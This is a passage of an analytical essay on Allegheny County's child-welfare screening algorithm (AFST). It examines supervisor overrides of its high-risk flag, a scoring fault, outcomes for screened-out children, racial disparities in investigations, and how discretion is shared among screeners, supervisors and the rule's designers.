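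Staff also look for more than the risk of removal. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues built two models from 46,544 Allegheny County referrals made between 2010 and 2014. One predicted removals, as the AFST does, and the other predicted whether staff would screen a referral in. Among investigated referrals, those the second model ranked highest resulted in services, or in a finding that the allegation was true, substantially more often than those the first model ranked highest, and in removal much less often.

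Staff were therefore responding to real needs that a removal score misses. This supports investigating a family with a low score more than it supports declining to investigate one with a high score, because it doesn't show that staff can tell when a high score is a false alarm.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A fault in Version 1 let researchers see what staff did when the flag was wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied it in the 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Some of the tool's live database queries returned zero for records that existed, so the model could score a child with several earlier referrals as if the child had none. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes what may be the same fault in its 2019 FAQ. It says programmers had pointed some variables at tables of finished records, but the data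 was still in temporary tables during screening.

The researchers recalculated what each score should have been. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but a small error near the cutoff could still add or remove a flag. (Some differences had a more ordinary cause, such as staff naming a different person as the alleged perpetrator after the screener had run the score.)

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares decisions from August 2016 through December 2017, after the scoring tool launched, with decisions from January 2015 through July 2016. It excludes referrals with no score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. This leaves 11,802 referrals, covering 27,575 child records. That total probably refers only to the period after the launch, since the paper's 2022 version counts 10,946 referrals after it and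 12,680 before.

| Referrals | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| Tool displayed a flag | 66% |
| Tool displayed a flag by mistake | 57% |
| Correct score deserved a flag, before the launch | 58% |
| Correct score deserved a flag, after the launch | 71% |

Supervisors therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags.

There is stronger evidence that staff caught scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county accepted for service more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

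The researchers attribute the rise from 58% to 71% to the tool, since it came in the month the tool launched. The flag can't be the whole reason, because staff screened in referrals that should have been flagged about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The 2022 version suggests that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family histories in general. If so, part of the increase would have happened without a default.

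### Did staff notice the errors?

These results show that staff didn't follow the displayed score blindly, but it is harder to tell whether they noticed that particular scores were wrong. A screener who ignored the tool and relied on the call and the records would produce the same pattern, because the records were correct even when the score was wrong.

Some screeners may have worked this way. In the Hornby Zeller survey of February 2017, 39% said they always or almost always used the tool, and 28% apparently didn't use it even occasionally. These percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people. The study also covers late 2017, when staff sorted some referrals before the scores arrived, so the scores couldn't have misled them in those cases.

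The errors weren't random, either, since the researchers could partly predict from the data which scores would be wrong. A query that wrongly returns zero can only affect a family that has a record, so the underscored families may have been in more trouble than other families with the same correct score. That would also help explain why staff investigated so many of them.

Still, it matters that staff had the means to correct the tool. The researchers point out that screeners could use the call itself and the original records, and that many had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. Anyone who joined the hotline after August 2016 has learned the job with a score on the screen, and the researchers ask whether these later hires would do as well.

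The survey gives some reason for concern about this. More than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Some had already looked through the records, while others thought another search was unnecessary because the score already used the same data. The second group would have nothing to check the score against. Version 2 may also make errors slightly harder to spot because its high-risk notice hides the number.

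Several workers have asked the county to show the reasons for a score, but it isn't clear this would help. The researchers note that staff might have spotted the fault if they had seen the wrong inputs. But a tidy list of factors might also have led them not to open the original records.

### The later version of the study

The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* is more cautious about mistaken flags and reports that only 41 referrals had one. If the 57% in the earlier version came from a similar number of referrals, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, a range that includes 66%.

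The researchers also fitted a logistic regression that adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation, the screener and the month. A mistaken flag, together with the inflated score behind it, was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation (p = 0.02). Once investigated, these families had about 70% lower odds of being accepted for service or having a closed case reopened.

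The researchers set a strict 1% threshold for statistical significance, and neither result meets it. The second result also rests on fewer than 41 investigations. But both results are in the same direction, which the researchers take as a hint that the approval requirement led staff to open some investigations that weren't warranted.

This finding and the 2020 one can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. The earlier version compared mistaken flags with all flags, and staff appeared to resist the mistaken ones. The later version compared mistaken flags with similar referrals that had no flag, and staff appeared to give in to the flags. Supervisors may have overridden mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigated more of the wrongly flagged families than they would have without a flag.

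The main before-and-after result held up in the later version. The share of referrals deserving a flag that staff screened in rose from 65% before the launch to 77% after it, while the share for other referrals fell from 61% to 49%. All four rates are higher than in the 2020 version, but the rise for referrals that deserved a flag is about the same size.

Neither version is much help in judging ordinary overrides. Supervisors overrode about a third of all displayed flags, and the model must have produced nearly all of those flags as intended. Even a correctly calculated flag can identify a family that doesn't need an investigation, so judging those overrides requires knowing what happened to the children.

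### What happened after supervisors declined

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince followed children for 180 days after each episode. The table counts child episodes in families that met the high-risk rule, or would have met it in the years before the tool.

| Decision and period | Child episodes | Another episode within 180 days | Removal within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, January 2015 to July 2016 | 3,399 | 36.8% | 7.1% |
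| Screened in, January 2015 to July 2016 | 3,505 | 28.5% | 12.4% |
| Screened out, October 2019 to October 2020 | 928 | 36.4% | 2.8% |
| Screened in, October 2019 to October 2020 | 4,185 | 39.6% | 9.3% |

In the later period, 26 of the 928 overridden child episodes ended in a removal. The removal rate was more than three times as high among children whom supervisors screened in. The difference in the rate of new episodes, 36.4% against 39.6%, is small enough to be due to chance.

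This is roughly what sound overrides would look like. Supervisors seem to have overridden the cutoff for the flagged families whose children were least likely to be removed, using information from the call or the records that the score didn't capture.

Children screened out by a supervisor's override were still removed from their homes more often than screened-out children in lower risk categories. The removal rate was 1.4% in the next category down, half the rate after an override, and 0.3% under the low-risk protocol. After adjusting for differences between families, the evaluators estimate that about 20% of children screened out at the high-risk level would have a new episode that the county investigated within 180 days. About 6% would have one that ended with the county accepting the family for service.

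Better decisions by supervisors and the change in the rule on open cases could both have contributed to the fall from 7.1% to 2.8%. Supervisors were declining far fewer families, and may have declined only the clearest cases. The rule change would have lowered the rate because families with open cases already had a caseworker who could ask a court to remove a child, and by 2019 most of them had left the screened-out group for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgment.

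### The outcome that nobody sees

The low removal rate after overrides can't prove that the overrides were sound, because an investigation itself makes removal more likely. It puts a caseworker in the home who can find a danger and take it to a judge. Even if supervisors had declined flagged referrals at random, the children they declined would probably have had fewer removals over the next six months than the children whose referrals were investigated.

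New reports are an ambiguous measure too. An investigation can increase them by bringing a family into contact with more professionals who might report it. It can also reduce them by leading to help that makes another report unnecessary, or to the child's removal from the home. The pandemic also reduced reporting during much of the later period.

To judge an override, a researcher would need to know both the harm a child would suffer if the county investigates (Y₁) and the harm the same child would suffer if it does not (Y₀). The protection an override gives up is Y₀ − Y₁, which has to be weighed against the burden of the investigation. However, researchers can observe only Y₀ for the 928 overridden child episodes and only Y₁ for the other 4,185.

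De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss the selective labels problem, in which a human decision determines which outcomes get recorded. An investigation, for example, has a result only if someone chose to investigate. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that were decided differently, but this fails for any kind of case that staff always decide the same way.

If investigating the overridden families had led to removals at the screened-in group's rate of 9.3%, courts would have removed about 87 children instead of 26. Supervisors might have left the additional 61 children in danger or spared them a needless separation, and removal rates can't show which. The true number of additional removals would probably be lower than 61, because supervisors did not choose these families at random.

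Counting all flagged children together avoids one of these problems, because how supervisors sorted them no longer matters. In 2015 and 2016, about 9.7% of children who would have met the rule were removed within 180 days. In the later period, about 8.2% were, even though supervisors investigated a much larger share of them. The additional investigations didn't produce an obvious increase in removals, but the pandemic and policy changes could have hidden one, since removals also fell for children in abuse cases, where the score isn't used in screening.

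### What the additional investigations found

Another way to judge refusals is by what happened when they became rarer. If staff had been declining to investigate flagged families who didn't need help, the investigations that replaced those refusals should have found little.

The unadjusted figures suggest that the added investigations were as productive as the others. The county took further action after 48% of investigations of high-risk children in 2015 and 2016 and after 51% in 2019 and 2020. But the evaluators count a link to an open case as further action, so once the county began investigating most reports about families with open cases, many of those investigations would have counted as productive almost automatically.

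After adjustment for open cases and other factors, the rate fell from 48.5% to 38.7%. It also fell for abuse referrals at the same risk level, from 32.9% to 25.2%. The score is not used to decide whether to investigate those referrals, so other changes in policy or practice probably caused some of the fall.

Combining these rates with the adjusted rise in screen-ins, from 55.8% to 77.2%, gives a rough estimate for the additional investigations alone. The estimate depends on how far the rate would have fallen anyway.

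| Assumed fall in the rate for other reasons | Additional investigations that led to further action |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| As many percentage points as for abuse referrals | 33% |
| The same proportion as for abuse referrals | 43% |

The evidence is compatible with both 13% and 43%. If the figure is 13%, most of the earlier refusals look sensible. If it is 43%, the additional investigations were more productive than the average investigation of a flagged family in 2019 and 2020, which would suggest that staff had been declining the wrong families. The evidence is also more informative about the refusals that stopped than about the 928 that remained, which were presumably the ones supervisors felt surest about.

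Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey's study deals with the unseen outcome more convincingly because it compares nearly alike families on either side of the cutoff. It found fewer injuries just above the cutoff, which suggests that some families near it benefited from an investigation that a supervisor might have declined. That benefit has to be weighed against a parent's higher risk of jail.

Researchers could also compare supervisors who override often with supervisors who seldom do. If both received similar referrals, any difference in what later happened to the children would come from the supervisors' decisions. But referrals don't reach staff at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that different kinds of calls arrive at different times of the day and week, so researchers would have to compare supervisors who work similar shifts.

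### Older children and the hospital records

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes many of the overrides under Version 1 to cases involving older children with long records and allegations that sounded minor. It says hospital data confirms that these children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury.

If that is right, many overrides were disagreements about what an investigation is for. The hospital evidence supports a higher estimate of the danger, but it doesn't show that an investigation would reduce that danger. An override can be unsound only if the investigation would have been worth its burden.

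The evidence linking Version 2 scores to danger is reasonably good. The developers checked the link between scores and hospital visits in four ways. Two of the checks counted only visits that came after the score, so the injury could not have prompted the report.

But the absolute risk is small. Under Version 1, only about one in 150 children with a removal score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-harm or suicide. Even if an investigation prevented half of those visits, which nobody has shown, the county would have to investigate about 300 such children to prevent one. That could be worthwhile for an outcome this serious. But because the visits are so rare, a supervisor could decline hundreds of these referrals without ever seeing one followed by such a visit, so supervisors would not learn of the risk from experience alone.

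The hospital comparisons group children by score, not by whether a supervisor had declined to investigate them. If supervisors declined to investigate the safer teenagers, those teenagers would face less danger than the average for their score. If supervisors decided mainly based on the allegation, as the department believes, the teenagers they declined to investigate could face just as much danger as the average.

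The county could test this with records it already has. Every override of a flagged referral comes with a written reason, and the children's ages and the allegations are on file. Linking those overrides to later hospital visits would show whether the older children whose referrals supervisors declined were hurt more often than other children with similar allegations. The comparison wouldn't show whether an investigation would have helped them.

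A supervisor can open an investigation or close the referral, perhaps after a field visit, but for some of these young people neither may be a good option. A boy who needs mental health care, for example, may not get it either way, even when the override is a sound decision not to investigate.

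## How the cutoff and its overrides affect Black and white families

Black people make up about 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but roughly half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. This imbalance arises before hotline staff run the score, so a screening rule can't remove it, but the high-risk rule can widen or narrow the gap in investigations. Its effect depends on how many Black and white children it flags, how often supervisors override the flag for each group, and how much a flag raises the chance of an investigation.

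### The rule flags Black children more often

Between August 2016 and May 2018, under Version 1, 32.5% of Black children in GPS referrals met the cutoff, compared with 20.8% of white children. These figures count a child once for each report and exclude families with open cases.

These figures correct the two rates of 36.9% and 22.5% reported in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which were based on county files. In April 2022, county staff recommended a different dataset and better ways of identifying individual children and open cases. The researchers reran their analysis within days and published the results as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

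The Associated Press reported the corrected rates that month in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*. It later covered Oregon's decision to stop using its own algorithm. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute that decision to concerns about the effect on Black families.

Race isn't a variable in the model, but family size may help explain the difference, since referrals involving Black children tend to include more children. That would fit the ACLU's finding that household scoring raises scores more for Black households.

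The records used to calculate the score may matter more. Six call screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. One screener said that people with private insurance "go to private therapists", whose records the county doesn't have. The county has answered part of this complaint. Under Version 1, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. But one supervisor noted that other records that often accompany poverty, such as those of public mental health treatment, could still raise a score.

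A family's record also depends on who chooses to report it, because a report that nobody makes can't add to a child's score the next time someone calls. The researchers watched a screener review a referral about a 15-year-old boy who hadn't seen a dentist in five years and needed nine root canals and seven fillings. The dentist had known about the missed appointments but had not reported the family. The screener believed this was because the boy was white, though that was one worker's guess about the dentist's motive.

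### Supervisors now override the flag about equally often

The best evidence on overrides by race comes from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who extended their adjusted regression to estimate screen-in rates by race for flagged children.

| Children who met the high-risk rule, or would have | White, screened in | Black, screened in | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 to July 2016, before any tool | 51.6% | 58.7% | 7.1 (4.5 to 9.7) |
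| October 2019 to October 2020 | 78.3% | 77.6% | −0.7 (−3.3 to 1.8) |

Before the tool, staff were noticeably more willing to screen out a high-risk white family than a Black family with similar characteristics. In the later period, supervisors overrode the flag for about 22% of Black children and 22% of white children, after adjustment.

The gap closed because investigations rose more for white children (27 points) than for Black children (19 points). This would be a clear improvement to someone who thinks the county was overlooking white children in danger, but little comfort to someone who thinks it investigates too many Black families.

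These are adjusted estimates, and the evaluators' unadjusted tables don't divide the flagged children by race. There is also less evidence about Version 1, when overrides were more common. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* did not find that staff followed the tool differently by race in a way that would compound earlier injustices, but it examined adherence in general, not only overrides of the flag.

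### What Cheng and colleagues found

Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers reduced a racial disparity the algorithm would have produced by itself. Their data from after the tool's launch contained 51,750 child records on 24,250 GPS referrals. They compared staff's actual decisions with the results of a hypothetical policy under which the county investigated every referral scoring 15 or more and closed all the others.

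The hypothetical policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 points. Staff actually screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points. In the corrected data, the gap was 17.9 points under the policy and 7.1 points under staff decisions.

The county has never had such a policy. The researchers chose 15 because the tool labels scores of 15 and above as high, and because that cutoff would have produced about as many investigations as staff did. It gave the second-largest racial gap of the cutoffs they tried, but every cutoff from 10 to 20 gave a larger gap than staff did. Investigating only the children who met the county's own rule, with no overrides, would have produced a gap of 11.7 points in the corrected data.

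It would be easy to conclude that supervisors were excusing high-scoring Black families more readily than white ones. The shares published in the original paper imply the opposite:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 15 or more | 71% | 51% |
| Screened in, among those scoring 15 or more | 69% | 65% |
| Screened in, among those scoring below 15 | 45% | 40% |

(The paper's running text gives inconsistent figures for some of these groups, but its totals settle them.)

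Staff screened out 31% of high-scoring Black children and 35% of high-scoring white children. In both score ranges, they were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child. But the overall gap was smaller than under the hypothetical policy, because staff often departed from the score in both directions and more Black children had high scores. If staff had decided every referral by coin toss, the gap would have almost disappeared. The finding is a good argument against letting the score decide automatically, but it doesn't show that workers recognized and corrected racial bias in particular scores.

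The gap between Black and white families in staff decisions narrowed only slightly after the tool launched, from 7.8 points to 7.1 points in the corrected data.

Cheng and colleagues don't claim that workers set out to close the gap. A supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Seven of the 13 workers they interviewed said they did not base decisions on a family's race. Five screeners said they considered race to allow for bias in who gets reported. "Colorblind assessment also feels like it's ignoring the point," one of them said.

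The researchers also saw how an ordinary disagreement with the score could have this effect. One screener wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, which left little reason to investigate the family. The family had many earlier referrals and had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times. If more Black families have long records, discounting old records will spare more Black families an investigation, whatever the screener thinks about race.

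In the original paper, supervisors screened out 21.0% of children flagged as mandatory, far below the county's 39% of flagged referrals under Version 1. Counting children rather than referrals explains some of the difference, but the original data also overstated screen-ins by roughly ten points, so 21.0% is probably too low. The paper also found the algorithm 4.5 points more accurate than staff at predicting removals and new referrals. In the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

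### How the gap changed after the county introduced the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made before it. They point out that an algorithm acting alone is the wrong comparison for a county that never planned to use one that way.

Two of the three researchers have a stake in the answer. Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein built the AFST under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics consulting company. They disclose all of this. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead author, reports no such ties. (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also worked under contract to the county, as evaluators. Cheng and colleagues depended on it for data and access but did their analysis independently.)

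The study covers 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 through September 2019, excluding families with open cases. It counts a referral as Black if at least one child on it is Black, and as white if at least one child is white and none is Black. In simplified form, the main regression is

screened in = β₀ Black + β₁ After + β₂ (Black × After) + controls + error.

β₀ is the racial gap before the tool and β₂ is the change in that gap afterward. The controls include the allegation, the type of reporter, the number of children and their ages.

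White families are the comparison group, but the tool affected them too, so β₂ can't show what happened to either group separately. β₂ measures the tool's effect only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The researchers found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, though their quarterly estimates are noisy.

Before the tool was introduced, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. That gap fell by 3.3 points afterward. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

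The largest change was at scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell from 9.2 points to 3.2. In a June 2023 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues reported a fall from 10.6 points to 1.8, but for scores of 19 and 20 only. The published version is better to cite because its range matches the county's cutoff and its data end before the pandemic. Neither version's figures cover exactly the referrals that were flagged, because the researchers rescored older referrals with the 2019 model and some of these had lower scores at the time.

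The yearly results suggest that the default had a lasting effect, while the rest of the change may have faded. Across all scores, the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, but at scores of 18 to 20 it stayed lower. In Larimer County, Colorado, where no default applies, *Better Together?* found that access to the score narrowed the racial gap among low-scoring children instead. But that result rests on few Black families, because only about 4% of the children involved with the agency there were Black.

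Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured mistakes by checking whether children were removed from home within six months. Referrals that staff screened out but that ended in removal fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of all white referrals, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of all Black referrals. Investigations with no removal also became slightly less common in both groups, though they became more common among referrals with the highest scores.

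The researchers conclude that the tool probably left both groups better off. Both kinds of mistake fell, which is evidence for this, since simply investigating more families would reduce one kind and increase the other. But removal is as imperfect a test here as it was for judging overrides, and an investigation that led to useful help at home counts as a mistake.

### Why the gap can widen and narrow at once

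Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation seems to support opposite conclusions depending on which of its tables one reads. The unadjusted gap in screen-ins doubled, from 6.7 points in 2015 and 2016 to 13.5 points in 2019 and 2020. After adjustment for risk category and other factors, it fell from 5.0 points to 3.4. (The adjusted fall of 1.6 points is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 0.2.)

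Both results can be correct. Suppose people report 100 Black children and 100 white children, and the rule would flag 40 of the Black children and 20 of the white children. Before the rule takes effect, staff investigate the Black children it would flag more readily than the white children it would flag. Afterward, they treat these two groups identically.

| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
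|---|---|---|---|
| Before: high-risk | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 |
| Before: everyone else | 24 of 60 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0 |
| Before: total | 48 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 6 |
| After: high-risk | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 |
| After: everyone else | 21 of 60 (35%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 0 |
| After: total | 53 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 9 |

The unequal treatment has gone, yet the total gap has grown from 6 points to 9. When staff treat both groups alike within each risk category, the total gap is

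(share of Black children flagged − share of white children flagged) × (screen-in rate if flagged − screen-in rate if not).

Here that is 0.20 × 0.45, or 9 points. A default increases the second term, so it widens the total gap whenever the rule flags one group more often.

The county's figures suggest that much of the actual increase in the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates came from the growing difference in how often staff screened in high-risk children and everyone else. In 2015 and 2016, staff screened in 51% of high-risk children and 44% of everyone else. By 2019 and 2020, the rates were 82% and 39%. If the later rule flagged Black children as high-risk 11.7 percentage points more often than white children, as Version 1 did, this difference would have contributed about 0.8 points to the gap in the first period and 5.0 points in the second. That increase accounts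 for roughly four of the nearly seven points by which the raw gap grew.

The change in the rule on open cases may account for some of the rest, if Black families were more likely to have an open case. Rittenhouse and colleagues excluded families with open cases and stopped at September 2019. Those choices help explain why they found a smaller raw gap after the launch while the evaluators found a larger one.

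Overrides reduce the total gap even when supervisors are equally willing to override flags for both groups, because fewer flagged referrals lead to an investigation. On the same assumptions, the 18% override rate in the later period kept the gap about two points smaller than it would have been without overrides. If the county made overrides harder to get, it would probably widen the raw gap without treating any two families with the same score differently.

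### Which gap matters

Comparing families with the same score makes sense only if the score means the same thing for both groups. If Black families have longer records partly because people report them more readily, adjusting for the score hides some of the inequality. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, whom Cheng and colleagues quote, attributes the large number of Black children under state supervision to discrimination within the system and to racist institutions outside it. On that view, the raw gap, which is wider, measures the inequality more accurately, and treating flagged families equally passes along a bias already in the data.

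Defenders of the tool reply that some of the difference in danger is real. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty contributes to maltreatment, and that racial differences in confirmed abuse resemble those in infant mortality. If so, investigating equal shares of Black and white children would overlook more Black children who need protection. But the same researchers also cite evidence of unequal treatment. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment in a Michigan study, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care. Both explanations are probably partly true, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince caution that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group.

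Outcomes after screening give some support to each side. The evaluators' counts imply that the raw Black-white gap in removals within 180 days of a GPS episode fell from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2, even as the gap in investigations doubled. Using CPS referrals as a comparison group, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the removal gap by 1.7 points, or about half, though the result was only marginally significant. The additional investigations of Black families evidently didn't bring a matching rise in removals. A critic could argue that many of those investigations were therefore unnecessary, and a defender could reply that early help kept children at home.

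Any plan to close the raw gap by investigating fewer Black families would also have to account for the children staff already screen out. In 2019 and 2020, 1.55% of screened-out Black children were removed from their homes within 180 days, compared with 0.49% of screened-out white children. These removals may reflect real danger, in which case the hotline was already missing more Black children than white ones, or they may reflect harsher treatment by caseworkers and judges, which changing the cutoff wouldn't fix.

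## Who ends up holding the discretion

The high-risk rule requires a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged referral, but supervisors approve every GPS decision, flagged or not. The requirement therefore doesn't show that the rule moves discretion from the screener who took the call to the supervisor, since either one's judgment may have led to the approved decision.

Discretion is the freedom that rules leave someone to choose between courses of action. Scholars in law and other fields understand the term in several ways, as Hupe explains in *Dimensions of Discretion* (2013). At a hotline, the most useful distinction is between being allowed to choose and determining the outcome.

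### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". For example, top executives have the formal authority to approve projects, but they often approve whatever their divisions propose, which gives the divisions much of the real authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort learning about the options. If the superior learns enough, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. Otherwise she accepts the recommendation, because their interests partly overlap and she might do worse by guessing. If E is the chance that the superior is well informed and e the chance that the subordinate is, the superior's judgment prevails with probability E and the subordinate's with probability (1 − E)e.

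Suppose a supervisor learns enough to form an independent view of 30% of flagged referrals, and the screener does so for 90%. The supervisor signs every decision but determines only 30% of them. The screener determines 90% of the other 70%, or 63% of the total. In the remaining 7%, neither knows enough, and the preset decision to investigate stands.

That calculation assumes that a poorly informed supervisor trusts the screener. But on a flagged referral, the supervisor can follow either the screener's recommendation or the decision already selected on the screen.

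| When poorly informed, the supervisor accepts | Supervisor's judgment prevails | Screener's judgment prevails | Default prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener's recommendation | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| The preset decision | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The supervisor knows the same amount in both rows, but in the second, real authority has passed from the screener to whoever wrote the rule. Requiring the supervisor's approval can therefore give discretion to the rule's author instead of the supervisor, especially when accepting the default is less work than defending the screener's view.

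In the model, screeners may also put less effort into their reports when supervisors check more closely. A screener's effort affects the outcome only when the supervisor relies on the report, so its value to the screener is proportional to 1 − E. If the supervisor becomes well informed about 60% of referrals instead of 30%, that value falls from 70% to 40% of its maximum. The effect may be small in practice, because screeners presumably care about the children and not only about getting their way.

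Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency have the opposite effect. Both give subordinates more real authority, because a superior who is short of time has to accept more recommendations without examining them. Child abuse hotlines often have both problems.

### Two accounts of who decides

Published descriptions of the hotline differ on who has formal authority over screening. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the call worker decides whether to screen in a referral and needs a supervisor's approval only to screen out a flagged one. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in its 2019 FAQ that only supervisors make screening decisions.

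According to the department's evaluation summary, before the tool, screeners mainly gathered information for a supervisor, who decided whether to investigate. The process was collaborative, but making recommendations was not the screener's main job. When the county launched the tool in 2016, it also gave screeners a larger role in making them.

The two accounts have quite different implications:

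| | If call workers decide | If supervisors decide |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary GPS referral | The screener can close it alone | The supervisor closes it after the screener's recommendation |
| What a flag changes | The screener loses the power to close the referral | The supervisor keeps that power but has more work to do to use it |
| What changed in 2016 | Discretion over high-risk families moved up | Screeners gained influence, and supervisors came under a new constraint |

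The county's account of formal authority is the better one, because the county should know its own rules and Kawakami and colleagues saw supervisors make the final decision when they observed the hotline. But the county's documents are slightly imprecise about who decides. One note in the FAQ leaves flagged referrals to the discretion of "the call screener and call screener supervisor", while another answer says "the intake manager" screened out more than a third of the highest-risk children. These may be different names for the same arrangement.

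The researchers may still have described everyday practice fairly well. Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers were far more likely to screen in referrals than less experienced ones, after adjusting for the score and other case features. If supervisors' judgment always prevailed, it shouldn't matter much which worker handled the referral. The comparison isn't conclusive, because senior workers may work different shifts and get different calls, but it suggests that the people below the supervisor have a good deal of authority in practice.

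That authority may be shrinking as senior workers leave, even without any change in the rules. The same study found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had learned the job before the tool existed.

### How screeners saw their role at the start

To evaluate the rollout, Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed 23 administrators and staff in July 2016, just before the launch. It surveyed screeners that September, five months before the survey described earlier, and in December it interviewed staff, service providers, advocates and people from the family court.

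The department's reported results don't suggest that screeners felt they had given up their judgment to the tool. By the second survey, all of them said they were adequately prepared to use it, and 94% said they understood what the score predicted and how it should inform decisions. Yet 44% expected the tool to have no effect on practice, and the same share expected it to strengthen practice. When a score looked wrong, screeners told a supervisor, checked the available data or contacted the technology staff.

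The share who thought the tool would weaken practice rose from 6% to 11%. In groups this small, that is probably a rise from one person to two. The surveys also covered only screeners, so they are little help in judging how supervisors saw their own role.

Hornby Zeller recommended that the county increase "user buy-in" and set benchmarks to promote use of the tool. This advice treats low use as a problem for managers to solve and gives less weight to the possibility that a screener who ignored a score had a good reason.

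### Sending someone to look

Field visits change who holds authority in another way. After the tool's launch, the county sent about 100 GPS referrals a month for a field visit. According to the evaluation summary, 82% of those visits took place because a child was under four, and 16% because staff wanted more information.

On those figures, hotline staff chose to send someone for more information about 16 times a month. The supervisor still makes the final decision after the visit, but the visiting worker has seen the home and knows things that nobody at the hotline does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor who orders a visit keeps formal authority but gives much of the real authority to the visiting worker. This may be a sensible use of discretion when a flag and a screener's recommendation conflict, but it also sends a worker to the family's door before anyone has decided to investigate.

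### Managers and analysts above the supervisor

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky made the classic argument that discretion in public agencies is concentrated among frontline staff. He described "street-level bureaucrats" as public employees who deal directly with individual citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this view, a hotline's screening policy consists of how its staff handle calls in practice.

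Requiring a superior's signature is one traditional way to restrain such workers. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the Dutch student grants agency once judged each applicant individually and their line managers signed off on the decisions. This gave managers some control over junior staff, but managers could be arbitrary too. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

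Computers then took over more of the work. By the early 1980s, grant officers could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept them, though they were still formally responsible. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, form processors replaced the officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

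Bovens and Zouridis call an agency "screen-level" when staff still handle cases but software determines much of what they do, and "system-level" when the software handles routine cases by itself. They argue that in a system-level agency, discretion moves to the designers, lawyers and technical staff who turn vague legal terms into precise instructions. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, chose one way of calculating travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation.

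People still discuss each referral at Allegheny's hotline, and supervisors can reject the default, so it isn't a system-level agency. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their argument to large agencies that apply detailed legal rules to thousands of routine cases. They expect automation to be harder where the law lists interests to weigh, and weighing interests is closer to what a supervisor does with a neglect report.

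The high-risk rule is easy to automate because it needs only a score and an age to select "screen in". The managers who approved it exercise discretion over thousands of families they will never hear about individually. They chose the cutoff, the age condition and the default, and they decided that a supervisor would have to give a reason only for overriding the default.

Technical staff can have a similar effect without intending to. Under Version 1, changes in how behavioral health diagnoses were classified made some of the model's variables much more or less common than in the data used to set their weights. The department explains in its FAQ that analysts had to detect such changes manually. Until someone corrected the problem, a family's score could change because an agency had reorganized its categories. A supervisor could hardly have detected this from one family's score.

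The screening staff who use the tool also helped decide what it measures. The county's leaders at first wanted to leave the current allegation out of the model because they thought the screener could assess it separately, but they gave way to the staff.

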